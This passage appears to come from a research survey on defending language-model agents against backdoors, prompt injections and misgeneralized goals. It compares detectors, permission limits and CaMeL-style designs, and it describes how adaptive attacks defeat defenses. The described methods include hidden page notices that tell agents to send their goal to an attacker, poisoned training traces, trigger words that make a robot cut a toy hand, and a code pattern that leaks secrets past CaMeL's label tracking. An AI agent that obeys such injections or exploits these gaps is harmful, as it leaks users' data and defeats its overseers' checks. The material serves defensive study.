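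Yi and colleagues defended against backdoors that have no fixed target output and instead make a model obey any harmful request that comes with the trigger. Their detector, BEAT, joins each incoming prompt to a harmful question that the model reliably refuses. If the model stops refusing, the prompt probably contains a trigger. BEAT's AUC averaged about 0.996 over eight backdoors with word, phrase or longer triggers. For the trigger made of sentence structure, the AUC was 0.937 with one harmful question and 0.965 with three.

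BEAT also detected jailbreaks, with an average AUC above 0.96, because they too have to overcome refusals. So the protection carried over from a backdoor to an adversarial input, but it would not extend to backdoors and injections that don't affect refusals.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Most of these detectors were tested against attackers who did not try to evade them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used automated searches that repeatedly revise an attack based on the last result, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

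| Defense against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model classifies the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model classifies the input | 71% |
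| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had held standard, unchanging attacks to success rates as low as 1%. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection, but the adaptive attack got past it in every case. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

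Miller and colleagues thought it plausible that an attacker would know the classifier, but less plausible that the attacker would also know the detector guarding it. The MELON result weakens the case for relying on that secrecy, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the detector. For the separate classifiers, though, Nasr and colleagues gave their search access to the detector's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have.

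MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and flags any action that the agent still takes. DualSentinel's recheck also assumes that an attack persists when the task changes. Pang and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, and an injection that can evade MELON's second run might also evade DualSentinel's recheck.

Later work mostly supports Nasr and colleagues. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested spotlighting, sandwiching, two classifiers, Data Sentinel, MELON and a training-based defense. On a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The real gap may be smaller, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40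 they had selected as vulnerable. He, Wang and colleagues argue that all these defenses examine the attacker's text, or the behavior it causes, and none checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. Their own method trains the model to make that check, and every adaptive attack they tried against it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The newest models resist better on their own, but not fully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an attacker who can retry, because 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success if each attempt were independent.

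In the November 2026 Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 cooperating AI agents search for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries each. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the search in 66% of scenarios, and six other models did so in between 1% and 10%. The team had switched off Google's outside filters, so these figures describe the models alone. In a smaller trial with the filters on, a weaker attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. The attacker and scenarios differed between the trials, so comparing them can't show how much the filters helped.

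In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that screened the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. Filtering is easier when the defender knows what must not get out. A customer's home address is harder to filter because a legitimate order has to contain it.

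A backdoor attacker has less room to adapt, because the defender can add a detector after the trigger is fixed. Yi and colleagues tried adapting the attack by poisoning fewer examples, so that the model would tie the trigger less tightly to the bad behavior. BEAT's AUC stayed above 0.99 with only 10 poisoned examples. But an attacker who expects a published detector can design the trigger to evade it, and Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have broken backdoor defenses in much the same way.

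### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that nobody evades can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Let $b$ be the share of requests that contain an attack. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot b}{\text{TPR}\cdot b+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-b)}$$

Suppose the shopping service handles a million requests, and its detector catches 99% of both kinds of attack but also flags 0.5% of harmless requests. If 1,000 requests contain injections, the detector catches 990 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 17% of alarms are real. If only 10 requests contain a backdoor trigger, it catches about 10 and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only 0.2% are real.

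The second case could well be typical of backdoors. Someone who plants prompt injections can scatter them over thousands of pages, but someone with a working backdoor has reason to use it sparingly, since each use risks exposing it. If 10 requests in a million are triggered, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. DualSentinel's false positive rate for backdoors on the smaller Qwen model was around 7%, which would mean about 70,000 false alarms per million requests.

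Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. An automatic second check is easy to run, but refusing 70,000 honest customers would be a serious problem, and a human reviewer who sees 7,000 false alarms for every real one will probably stop looking closely. The same arithmetic applies to detectors that read activations and to guard models that screen training data, though a false alarm during data screening may only mean that the developer loses a training example.

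### Why a misgeneralized goal escapes

With a misgeneralized goal, there is no malicious input to find. When the shopping agent sends a home address to an advertiser because the advertiser's web address was on the checkout page, nothing on that page is malicious.

Paraphrasing the page would keep the web address, and deleting the address could break honest orders on other sites. Marking the page as untrusted is meant to make the agent ignore instructions in it, but the page contains none. A classifier trained on known injections is unlikely to flag an ordinary advertisement. UniGuardian might detect that the agent's output depends heavily on the web address, but the output depends on it just as heavily when the address is the seller's and the agent acts correctly. DualSentinel has the same difficulty, because the agent copies either address with equal confidence.

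## Does limiting what an agent may do help whatever the cause?

Limiting what an agent may do can help against all three failures, because an action filter checks the proposed act regardless of what led the model to propose it. If the shopping agent can send data only to the seller's server, it can't send the customer's address to anyone else, whether the cause is a backdoor, an injected instruction or a misgeneralized goal. But someone has to write a rule that forbids the harmful act and that the agent can't change, and the rule will usually block some legitimate work too.

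### Why the cause drops out

Let $P(s)$ be the set of actions that the filter permits in situation $s$. The filter $F$ passes a permitted action and replaces any other with doing nothing:

$$F(a,s)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } a\in P(s)\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Let $H(a,s)\ge 0$ be the harm an action causes, and suppose that doing nothing causes none. Then for any weights $\theta$ and any observation $o$,

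$$H\big(F(\pi_\theta(o),s),\,s\big)\;\le\;\max_{a\in P(s)}H(a,s)$$

The right-hand side contains neither $\theta$ nor $o$, so the bound is the same whether the weights contain a backdoor, the observation contains an injection, or the model learned the wrong goal from clean data.

The bound covers a single action, so an agent that acts a hundred times can do up to a hundred times the harm unless the filter also keeps count. The bound also depends on the filter having the correct $s$. If the filter identifies the seller by reading the checkout page, anyone who can write on that page can change the limit.

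### Fixed permissions and sandboxes

A *permission* specifies which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A *sandbox* enforces similar limits from outside the agent's software, for example by running its browser on a machine that can reach only certain servers. Both apply the principle of *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It holds that a program should have only the access its task needs. For example, an agent that only compares kettle prices doesn't need access to the customer's address.

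Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. This matters most for the misgeneralized goal, because a developer who approves only the seller's server also blocks the advertiser's, even if they never thought about advertisers.

Permissions have also held up against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injections that another model kept revising based on whether they worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Only Progent, which restricts the agent to the tool calls that the user's request requires, still did so against the revised attacks. PIGuard, a text classifier that had blocked every fixed attack, let 28% of the revised ones succeed.

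An agent's permissions can be only as narrow as its task allows. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. A filter can't derive a short list of allowed actions from such a request.

Some tools are also too general for permissions to restrict usefully. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a click at given screen coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. In a browser, network requests are easier to restrict than clicks, but an agent that also operates desktop programs has no equivalent layer where a filter could intercept everything it does.

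### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Information-flow rules* restrict where data may go, instead of which tools an agent may use. The best-known agent design built on them is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It extends an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. For the kettle order, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

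1. The *planning model* reads the customer's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes the whole plan as a short program:

```
page  = open_page("kettle-shop.example")
price = ask_reader("What does the kettle cost?", page)
place_order("kettle-shop.example", home_address, price)
```

2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line, it passes the page to a *quarantined model*, which can read the page but has no tools. The quarantined model returns a value, here a price.
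3. The interpreter labels every value with its *sources*, meaning where it came from, and its *readers*, meaning who may receive it. The price has the web page as a source. The home address has the customer and the seller as its readers.
4. Before each tool call, a *policy* written by the developer examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Labels follow the data through later computations. If the program combines values $x$ and $y$ into $z$, for example by putting the address and the price into one message, then

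$$\text{sources}(z)=\text{sources}(x)\cup\text{sources}(y)\qquad \text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

So the message counts as untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may receive it.

Suppose the page says to send the address to another server. The planning model never reads this sentence, so it can't add a step to the program. The quarantined model does read it and may obey, but all it can do is return a false value. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injection that alters a recipient's address. A policy can stop this by refusing to send anything to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write such a rule for payments:

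$$\textbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\lor\text{amount tainted})\big)$$

**AG** means "at every step of every possible run", and a value is *tainted* if it depends on untrusted data.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo, the standard test for these designs, contains 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel, and 35 attacker goals for injections. The original CaMeL evaluation recorded two successful injections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that one was a "payment" task in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, and the other was a hotel review that happened to meet the benchmark's success criterion.

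Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with and without its policies:

| Planning model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating the plan from the data alone stopped nearly all these attacks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. With so few tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. But a comparable system that restricts information flow lost a similar share of tasks on AgentDojo's chat suite, so the drop is probably real.

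In two of the attacks that succeeded without policies, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine the agent's actions, which the plan was meant to prevent.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, recovers much of the lost usefulness by letting the planning model *endorse* chosen data, or mark it as trusted. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

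CaMeL also needs changes when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a group of agents to summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. The database also contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, including that instruction, into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model trusted the request and added the email to its plan. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the messaging agent treated data as an instruction because it came from another agent.

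The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. These averages cover five models, two of which accounted for most of the successful attacks. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The attacks did not adapt to the defense.

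On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drop depended on the model. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance, because the planning model has to write a program for screens it can't see. Foerster and colleagues had it prepare branches for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie notice and one without. On tasks that an undefended Claude agent had completed, their system succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and completed 57% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

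CaMeLoT tries to avoid wasted work by checking the whole plan before it runs. If a plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planning model an example of how, so the model can repair the plan. But the check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

### If the planning model has a backdoor

CaMeL was designed to defend against prompt injection, and the experiments above used planning models that nobody had tampered with. Foerster and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't modify the planner. If the attacker can modify it, how much protection remains depends first on where the trigger appears.

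In case (a), the trigger is a hidden element on the kettle page, which the planning model never reads. The quarantined model reads it and may have the same backdoor, but the most it can do is return a false value, just as it could after reading an injection. CaMeL's separation should therefore carry over to backdoors whose triggers are in untrusted material. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result.

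If the trigger is in the customer's request, such as the word "kettle", it reaches the planning model directly. The model can then write a program that sends the home address to the attacker, and the interpreter will run it. Some guarantees survive this and others don't:

| Guarantee | With a backdoored planning model |
|---|---|
| Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan | Still true, but the plan itself may be malicious |
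| The recipient must come from a trusted source | Fails if the planner's own text counts as trusted |
| Only approved readers may receive the address | Survives if the planner can't change the list of readers |
| The agent can't use tools it has no permission for | Survives |

The second guarantee fails because CaMeLoT labels any text that the planning model writes directly into the program as trusted. An attacker's server is tainted if its name came from a web page, but not if a backdoored planner wrote the name itself. A developer who wants protection from both attacks needs a rule about who may receive the address, and the list of permitted readers must come from outside the planning model.

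Garby and colleagues proved that in their system, even a "fully compromised" planning model can do only what the developer's tools and their policies permit, provided that the developer labeled the data correctly and the plan endorses no data. If the planner may endorse data, which means marking it as trusted, a backdoored planner can endorse an attacker's instructions. But endorsement weakens only the rules about trust, so a rule about who may read a home address still holds.

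CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in how its interpreter tracks secrets. In essence, the program is:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line changes `tmp`, and the interpreter labels `tmp` secret. The program then skips the change to `rich`. Because `rich` keeps its original public label, the policy lets the email through, and the attacker learns that the balance is high. A planner without a backdoor is unlikely to write this code by accident, but a backdoored one could write it on purpose and repeat it for every bit of a home address. An interpreter that was adequate against injections may therefore not be enough against a backdoor.

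### Trigger words in a robot's planner

The same problem has physical consequences in robots. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) backdoored the language models that plan household robots' tasks. Many robots use a large model on a central server, which the attacker can't alter. Each robot also has a *soft prompt*, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to its job. The attacker poisons the soft prompt's training data, or trains the soft prompt, so that a nonsense word in a request triggers a harmful plan.

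Across seven models, the trigger words produced the full harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases, while at least 99% of plans without a trigger were harmless. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. In a simulated home, all five backdoored models tested completed slightly more tasks on average than their clean versions. The researchers ran the attack on a real robot arm too. When told to "serve apple herical", it put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

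A limit on the robot's motion could stop this without detecting the trigger. Engineers define a *safe set* of positions $x$ with a function $h$ that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter then chooses the motion command $u$ closest to the planned one that doesn't approach the edge too fast:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{plan}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

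Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how strict the filter is. Let $h$ be the distance from the knife to the nearest hand, minus 0.3 meters, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. At 0.8 meters, the knife may approach the hand at up to 0.5 meters per second. At 0.3 meters, it may not approach at all. The filter prevents the robot from cutting any hand its sensors detect, but also from passing the knife to a cook who asks for it.

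The same filter would let the robot pour detergent into the coffee maker, because the movement itself isn't dangerous. Preventing that requires rules about objects and tasks. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which needs a designer to write general safety rules. It turns these into specific constraints for the robot's surroundings, then changes the robot's plan as little as possible to satisfy them.

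### A second model as judge

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) replaces written rules with a language model that judges the robot's plan. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the robot's surroundings, then goes through the plan one action at a time. A judge model labels each action malicious or not, and if the action passes, another model call adds its effects to the description. The updated description can reveal harm spread over many steps, such as pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and later serving coffee in it. A plan of 20 harmless actions takes about 40 model calls.

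To test the judge, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans, sometimes with five or more innocent steps between them. They did not run PROTEA on plans from a backdoored model, so their results show only that a judge can recognize such steps. They also compared PROTEA with simply showing the judge the whole plan at once:

| Judge | Whole plan: attacks caught | Whole plan: alarms that were real | PROTEA: attacks caught | PROTEA: alarms that were real |
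|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these models, judging plans step by step caught almost no additional attacks and raised many more false alarms. It did help three weaker judges, which had missed 21% to 49% of the malicious plans when they saw each plan whole. The *PROTEA* project page lists 1,438 plans. If about half were harmless, Grok-3-mini flagged roughly 40% of the harmless ones under PROTEA, compared with 7% when it saw the whole plan.

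Altaweel and colleagues blame excessive caution, since a judge that sees one action at a time may infer from a walk toward the trash can that the robot is about to throw something away. Small errors also add up, so a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions will stop a third of harmless 20-step plans.

The judge's prompt for single actions leaves out the user's request. This could help against MuTRAP, because even a judge with the same backdoor as the planner would not see a trigger word in the request. But the judge then can't check whether an action serves the request. Throwing away a phone is harmful unless the owner asked for it, and across all the models tested, judges most often missed plans that disposed of valuables.

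Text or images in the robot's surroundings can produce the same harmful plan as a trigger word. If a note on the fridge leads the planner to put a phone in the kettle, the judge evaluates the same dangerous step that a backdoor would have produced. Al Nahian and colleagues note that attackers often have to recompute adversarial text or visual patches for each new prompt, whereas a trigger works with any request.

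An image that fools the robot's vision is harder to defend against. Suppose a patch on a bottle of bleach makes the vision software identify it as milk. The judge then checks a plan to pour milk into a cup, which looks harmless. A motion filter can fail in the same way if the software doesn't detect a hand. A backdoor in the planner leaves the description of the surroundings accurate, so these checks may protect better against it than against adversarial images.

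### The three shopping agents under each limit

Going by how each limit works, one would expect these results for the three versions of the shopping agent, with the backdoor's trigger on the page:

| Limit | (a) Backdoor | (b) Injection | (c) Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seller's server is approved | Blocks the leak | Blocks the leak | Blocks the leak |
| All the marketplace's partners are approved, advertisers included | Blocks the leak unless the attacker is a partner | Blocks the leak unless the attacker is a partner | Fails |
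| CaMeL's separation alone | No added steps, but a false server name may get through | No added steps, but a false server name may get through | Fails if the plan takes the server's name from the page |
| CaMeL with a rule about who may read the address | Blocks the leak | Blocks the leak | Blocks the leak if advertisers aren't approved readers |
| At most one disclosure of the address per order | Allows one leak | Allows one leak | Allows one leak |
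| A second model judges each action | May notice an unknown server | May notice, unless the injection fools the judge too | May take the advertiser's server for the seller's |

The cap on disclosures is the closest equivalent to a motion limit, because it restricts how much an agent can disclose, whatever the purpose. It stops an agent from sending the same address to a hundred servers, but it doesn't protect the first customer.

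CaMeL's separation helps least with the misgeneralized goal. It keeps untrusted text from changing the plan, but here the trusted plan is already wrong. Only a limit on the recipient can stop the mistake, and a developer who approves every partner for convenience removes that protection. A judge must infer from the page which server belongs to the seller, and may use the same shortcut as the agent.

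### When a permitted action serves the wrong purpose

An agent can do harm without breaking any of these rules. A backdoored shopping agent could always choose an overpriced kettle from an approved seller. Similarly, in the failed banking cases, the user authorized the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker changed the bill. Garby and colleagues conclude that information-flow rules can't distinguish paying the real bill from paying the altered one. The only such rule that would stop the false payment would also stop the agent from paying any bill it reads in a file.

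Foerster and colleagues call a related attack *branch steering*. The attacker adds no steps to the agent's plan but makes the agent take the wrong branch of it. In their example, the plan includes closing a cookie notice, so the attacker disguises an advertisement as one. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code exposed a simple version of the fake notice but not a more elaborate one. In another attack, the researchers changed an advertisement's pixels so that the vision model misread the screen, and a second model checking the first failed to catch it.

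These cases show that a filter can't guarantee good behavior, but it can still limit the harm. An attacker who can only choose among approved sellers can't collect home addresses on their own server, and a $100 spending limit holds whatever causes the agent to overspend. The remaining harm still depends on how many agents share the fault. If the same backdoor makes 10,000 agents overspend by $100 each, the total is $1 million, even though every agent stayed within its limit. A limit across all customers, such as a pause when one seller's orders suddenly rise, would prevent some of this loss but would also interrupt orders during a genuine sale.

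The case for a strict limit is strongest when an action can't be undone. A customer can return an overpriced kettle but can't take back a home address once an advertiser has it. A developer could let the agent buy inexpensive goods freely but require it to ask the customer before sending personal data to a new recipient. This would allow some legitimate tasks that a fixed rule would block, since a new seller may be honest. However, the customer would have to decide something the agent's software can't, and a customer who is asked on every order may start approving requests without reading them.

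## Can an audit of training data and weights find each failure?

An audit of training data and weights can find some backdoors, but it reveals little about adversarial inputs and usually nothing about misgeneralized goals. An audit gives the developer a chance to discard a faulty model before it does any damage, while permissions and action filters limit the damage it does. For the shopping agent, an auditor could look for altered traces in the training data or for signs of a trigger in the weights. Both searches start from a guess about what the attacker did and tend to fail when the guess is wrong.

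### Auditing the data

A *provenance* check establishes where each training example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer can store a *hash* of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does, and check the file against it before training. This catches someone who swaps a file after the developer has approved it, but not someone who altered the source earlier, because the hash then matches the poisoned version. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

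*Outlier detection* looks at the examples themselves. In a common version for images, the auditor trains a model on the suspect data and records its activations $\phi(x_i)$ for every image in a class. Let $\bar\phi$ be their average and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. Each image then gets the score

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\big)^2$$

and the auditor removes the images with the highest scores. If the poisoned images share a trigger, their activations should lie together, away from the rest, and stretch the class in that direction. Weng and colleagues' results show how this can fail, since about half the images that their outlier method removed from the adversarially trained network's data were clean.

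### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, as researchers used to assume. For a large model, that share would be an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

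The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

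A data screen would have to find the 250 poisoned documents among some 155 million in the largest model's training data, assuming the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A screen with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 155,000 harmless documents, which a developer could easily discard but could never check by hand. The screen could miss some poisoned documents and still work, because removing more than 60% of the 250 would leave fewer than 100, too few to plant this backdoor. But an attacker who expected such a screen could plant 1,000 documents, and up to 400 might then get through.

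Random tokens are also unusually easy to spot, so a filter for unreadable text might have removed most of this poison. Poison that teaches an agent to post an address could read like normal text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They also mention an attack that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger would not find it.

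### How an injection becomes a backdoor

For agents, the most detailed test of these audits is *Malice in Agentland*. Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline by calling tools, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on working copies of websites. The malicious act was to send the customer's details, or the user's goal, to the attacker's server. These are the success rates for the three entry points described at the start:

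| Entry point | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies altered traces | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples |
| The base model already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| The attacker plants injections where a teacher agent collects traces | 100% with 200 poisoned traces | 91.65% with 1,242 poisoned examples |

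The altered traces had a sharp threshold, much like the poisoned documents. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97.1% of the time with 100. The trigger was a routine privacy notice in the customer's record. On WebArena, the trigger was an invisible page element containing text about web accessibility, and 225 was the smallest number of examples that had any effect.

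Performance tests wouldn't have exposed the attack. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 23% of the τ-Bench retail tasks before fine-tuning, 42% after clean fine-tuning, and 35% to 39% after poisoned fine-tuning. Without a clean version for comparison, a developer would have seen only an improvement.

The second row of the table seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues, who cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% by fine-tuning on clean data. But the training differed considerably. Boisvert and colleagues started from very heavily poisoned models, with 50% poisoning on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena. Their longest clean run on τ-Bench lasted only about 310 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor, while Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 updates. The result therefore shows that a short round of clean training doesn't remove the threat, but longer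 training might still have weakened the backdoor.

The third entry point is the most relevant to whether defenses carry over, because the attack begins as a prompt injection and ends as a backdoor. On WebArena, it worked as follows:

1. The attacker hides a notice in a web page saying that AI agents must register their goal at a certain address before they can use the site.
2. A teacher agent visits the page while collecting traces and sometimes obeys.
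3. Other models label each trace with a goal and rate its quality, and the developer keeps the traces with high ratings. Some of the poisoned ones pass.
4. The developer trains a smaller student agent on these traces, and the student learns to obey the notice.

Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the attack was more than ordinary prompt injection by trying the same injections on the student model before training. The injections' success rate rose from 17% before training to 100% afterward on τ-Bench, and from 41% to 91.65% on WebArena. Training had therefore turned an unreliable injection into a reliable trigger. These figures are for the exact text the teacher had read, so they don't show whether the student became more likely to follow injections in general.

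A defense against injections could also prevent the backdoor in this attack. If the teacher ignored the notice, or if an action filter blocked its request to an unknown server, no successful leak would enter the training data. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the attack works. A filter on the teacher could be strict because no customer is waiting for the teacher's output.

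### What the guard models and judges caught

Boisvert and colleagues ran four *guard models*, language models trained to flag harmful text, over the poisoned data. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, followed by the share of harmless ones:

| Guard model | Altered traces, WebArena | Altered traces, τ-Bench | Injected traces, WebArena | Injected traces, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
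| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

In most cells the two numbers are close, so the guard did little better than chance. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the harmless customer service traces because they contain addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service. A language model that screens training data is also open to adversarial inputs. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard missed every injected trace, and Boisvert and colleagues believe the injection text had jailbroken them.

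AprielGuard did much better on the injected web traces, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242, more than the 225 that had some effect in the first experiment but fewer than the 454 that made the attack reliable. Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would remain to compromise the agent. They may be right, but they don't report training an agent on the filtered data, and the two experiments used different triggers.

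They also had three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family judge the agent's behavior during the tasks. This is a check at run time, not an audit, but it has the same difficulty recognizing a harmful act:

| Judge | WebArena: attacks caught | WebArena: false alarms | τ-Bench: attacks caught | τ-Bench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
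| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

As a judge, GPT-5 mini was perfect on one benchmark and did more harm than good on the other. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the full context, since sending data to a server is harmful only if the task doesn't call for it. The judges' instructions may also have contributed to the difference, because they listed attempts to smuggle data out as something to look for on WebArena but not on τ-Bench.

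### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

An auditor with two copies of a model can subtract one from the other. The defense that Boisvert and colleagues tested, Watch the Weights, breaks the difference into separate directions of change:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}$$

Here $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions, and $\sigma_k$ is the size of the change along them. The method keeps the few directions with the largest $\sigma_k$. It then runs harmless examples through the model, records how strongly their activations line up with each direction, and flags any later input that falls outside the recorded range. A trigger should fall outside that range because it shifts activations along a direction that ordinary inputs don't.

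The method flagged every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the harmless examples used for calibration. On τ-Bench, most of these were general tool-calling exercises, so a routine airline booking looked abnormal. Calibration on WebArena failed even though it used 10,000 traces from the same environment, which another team had collected.

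The subtraction also shows only what changed between the two copies. If a developer downloads a backdoored base model and compares it with their own fine-tuned version, both contain the backdoor, so it largely cancels out. To find the backdoor this way, they would need a copy from before the poisoning.

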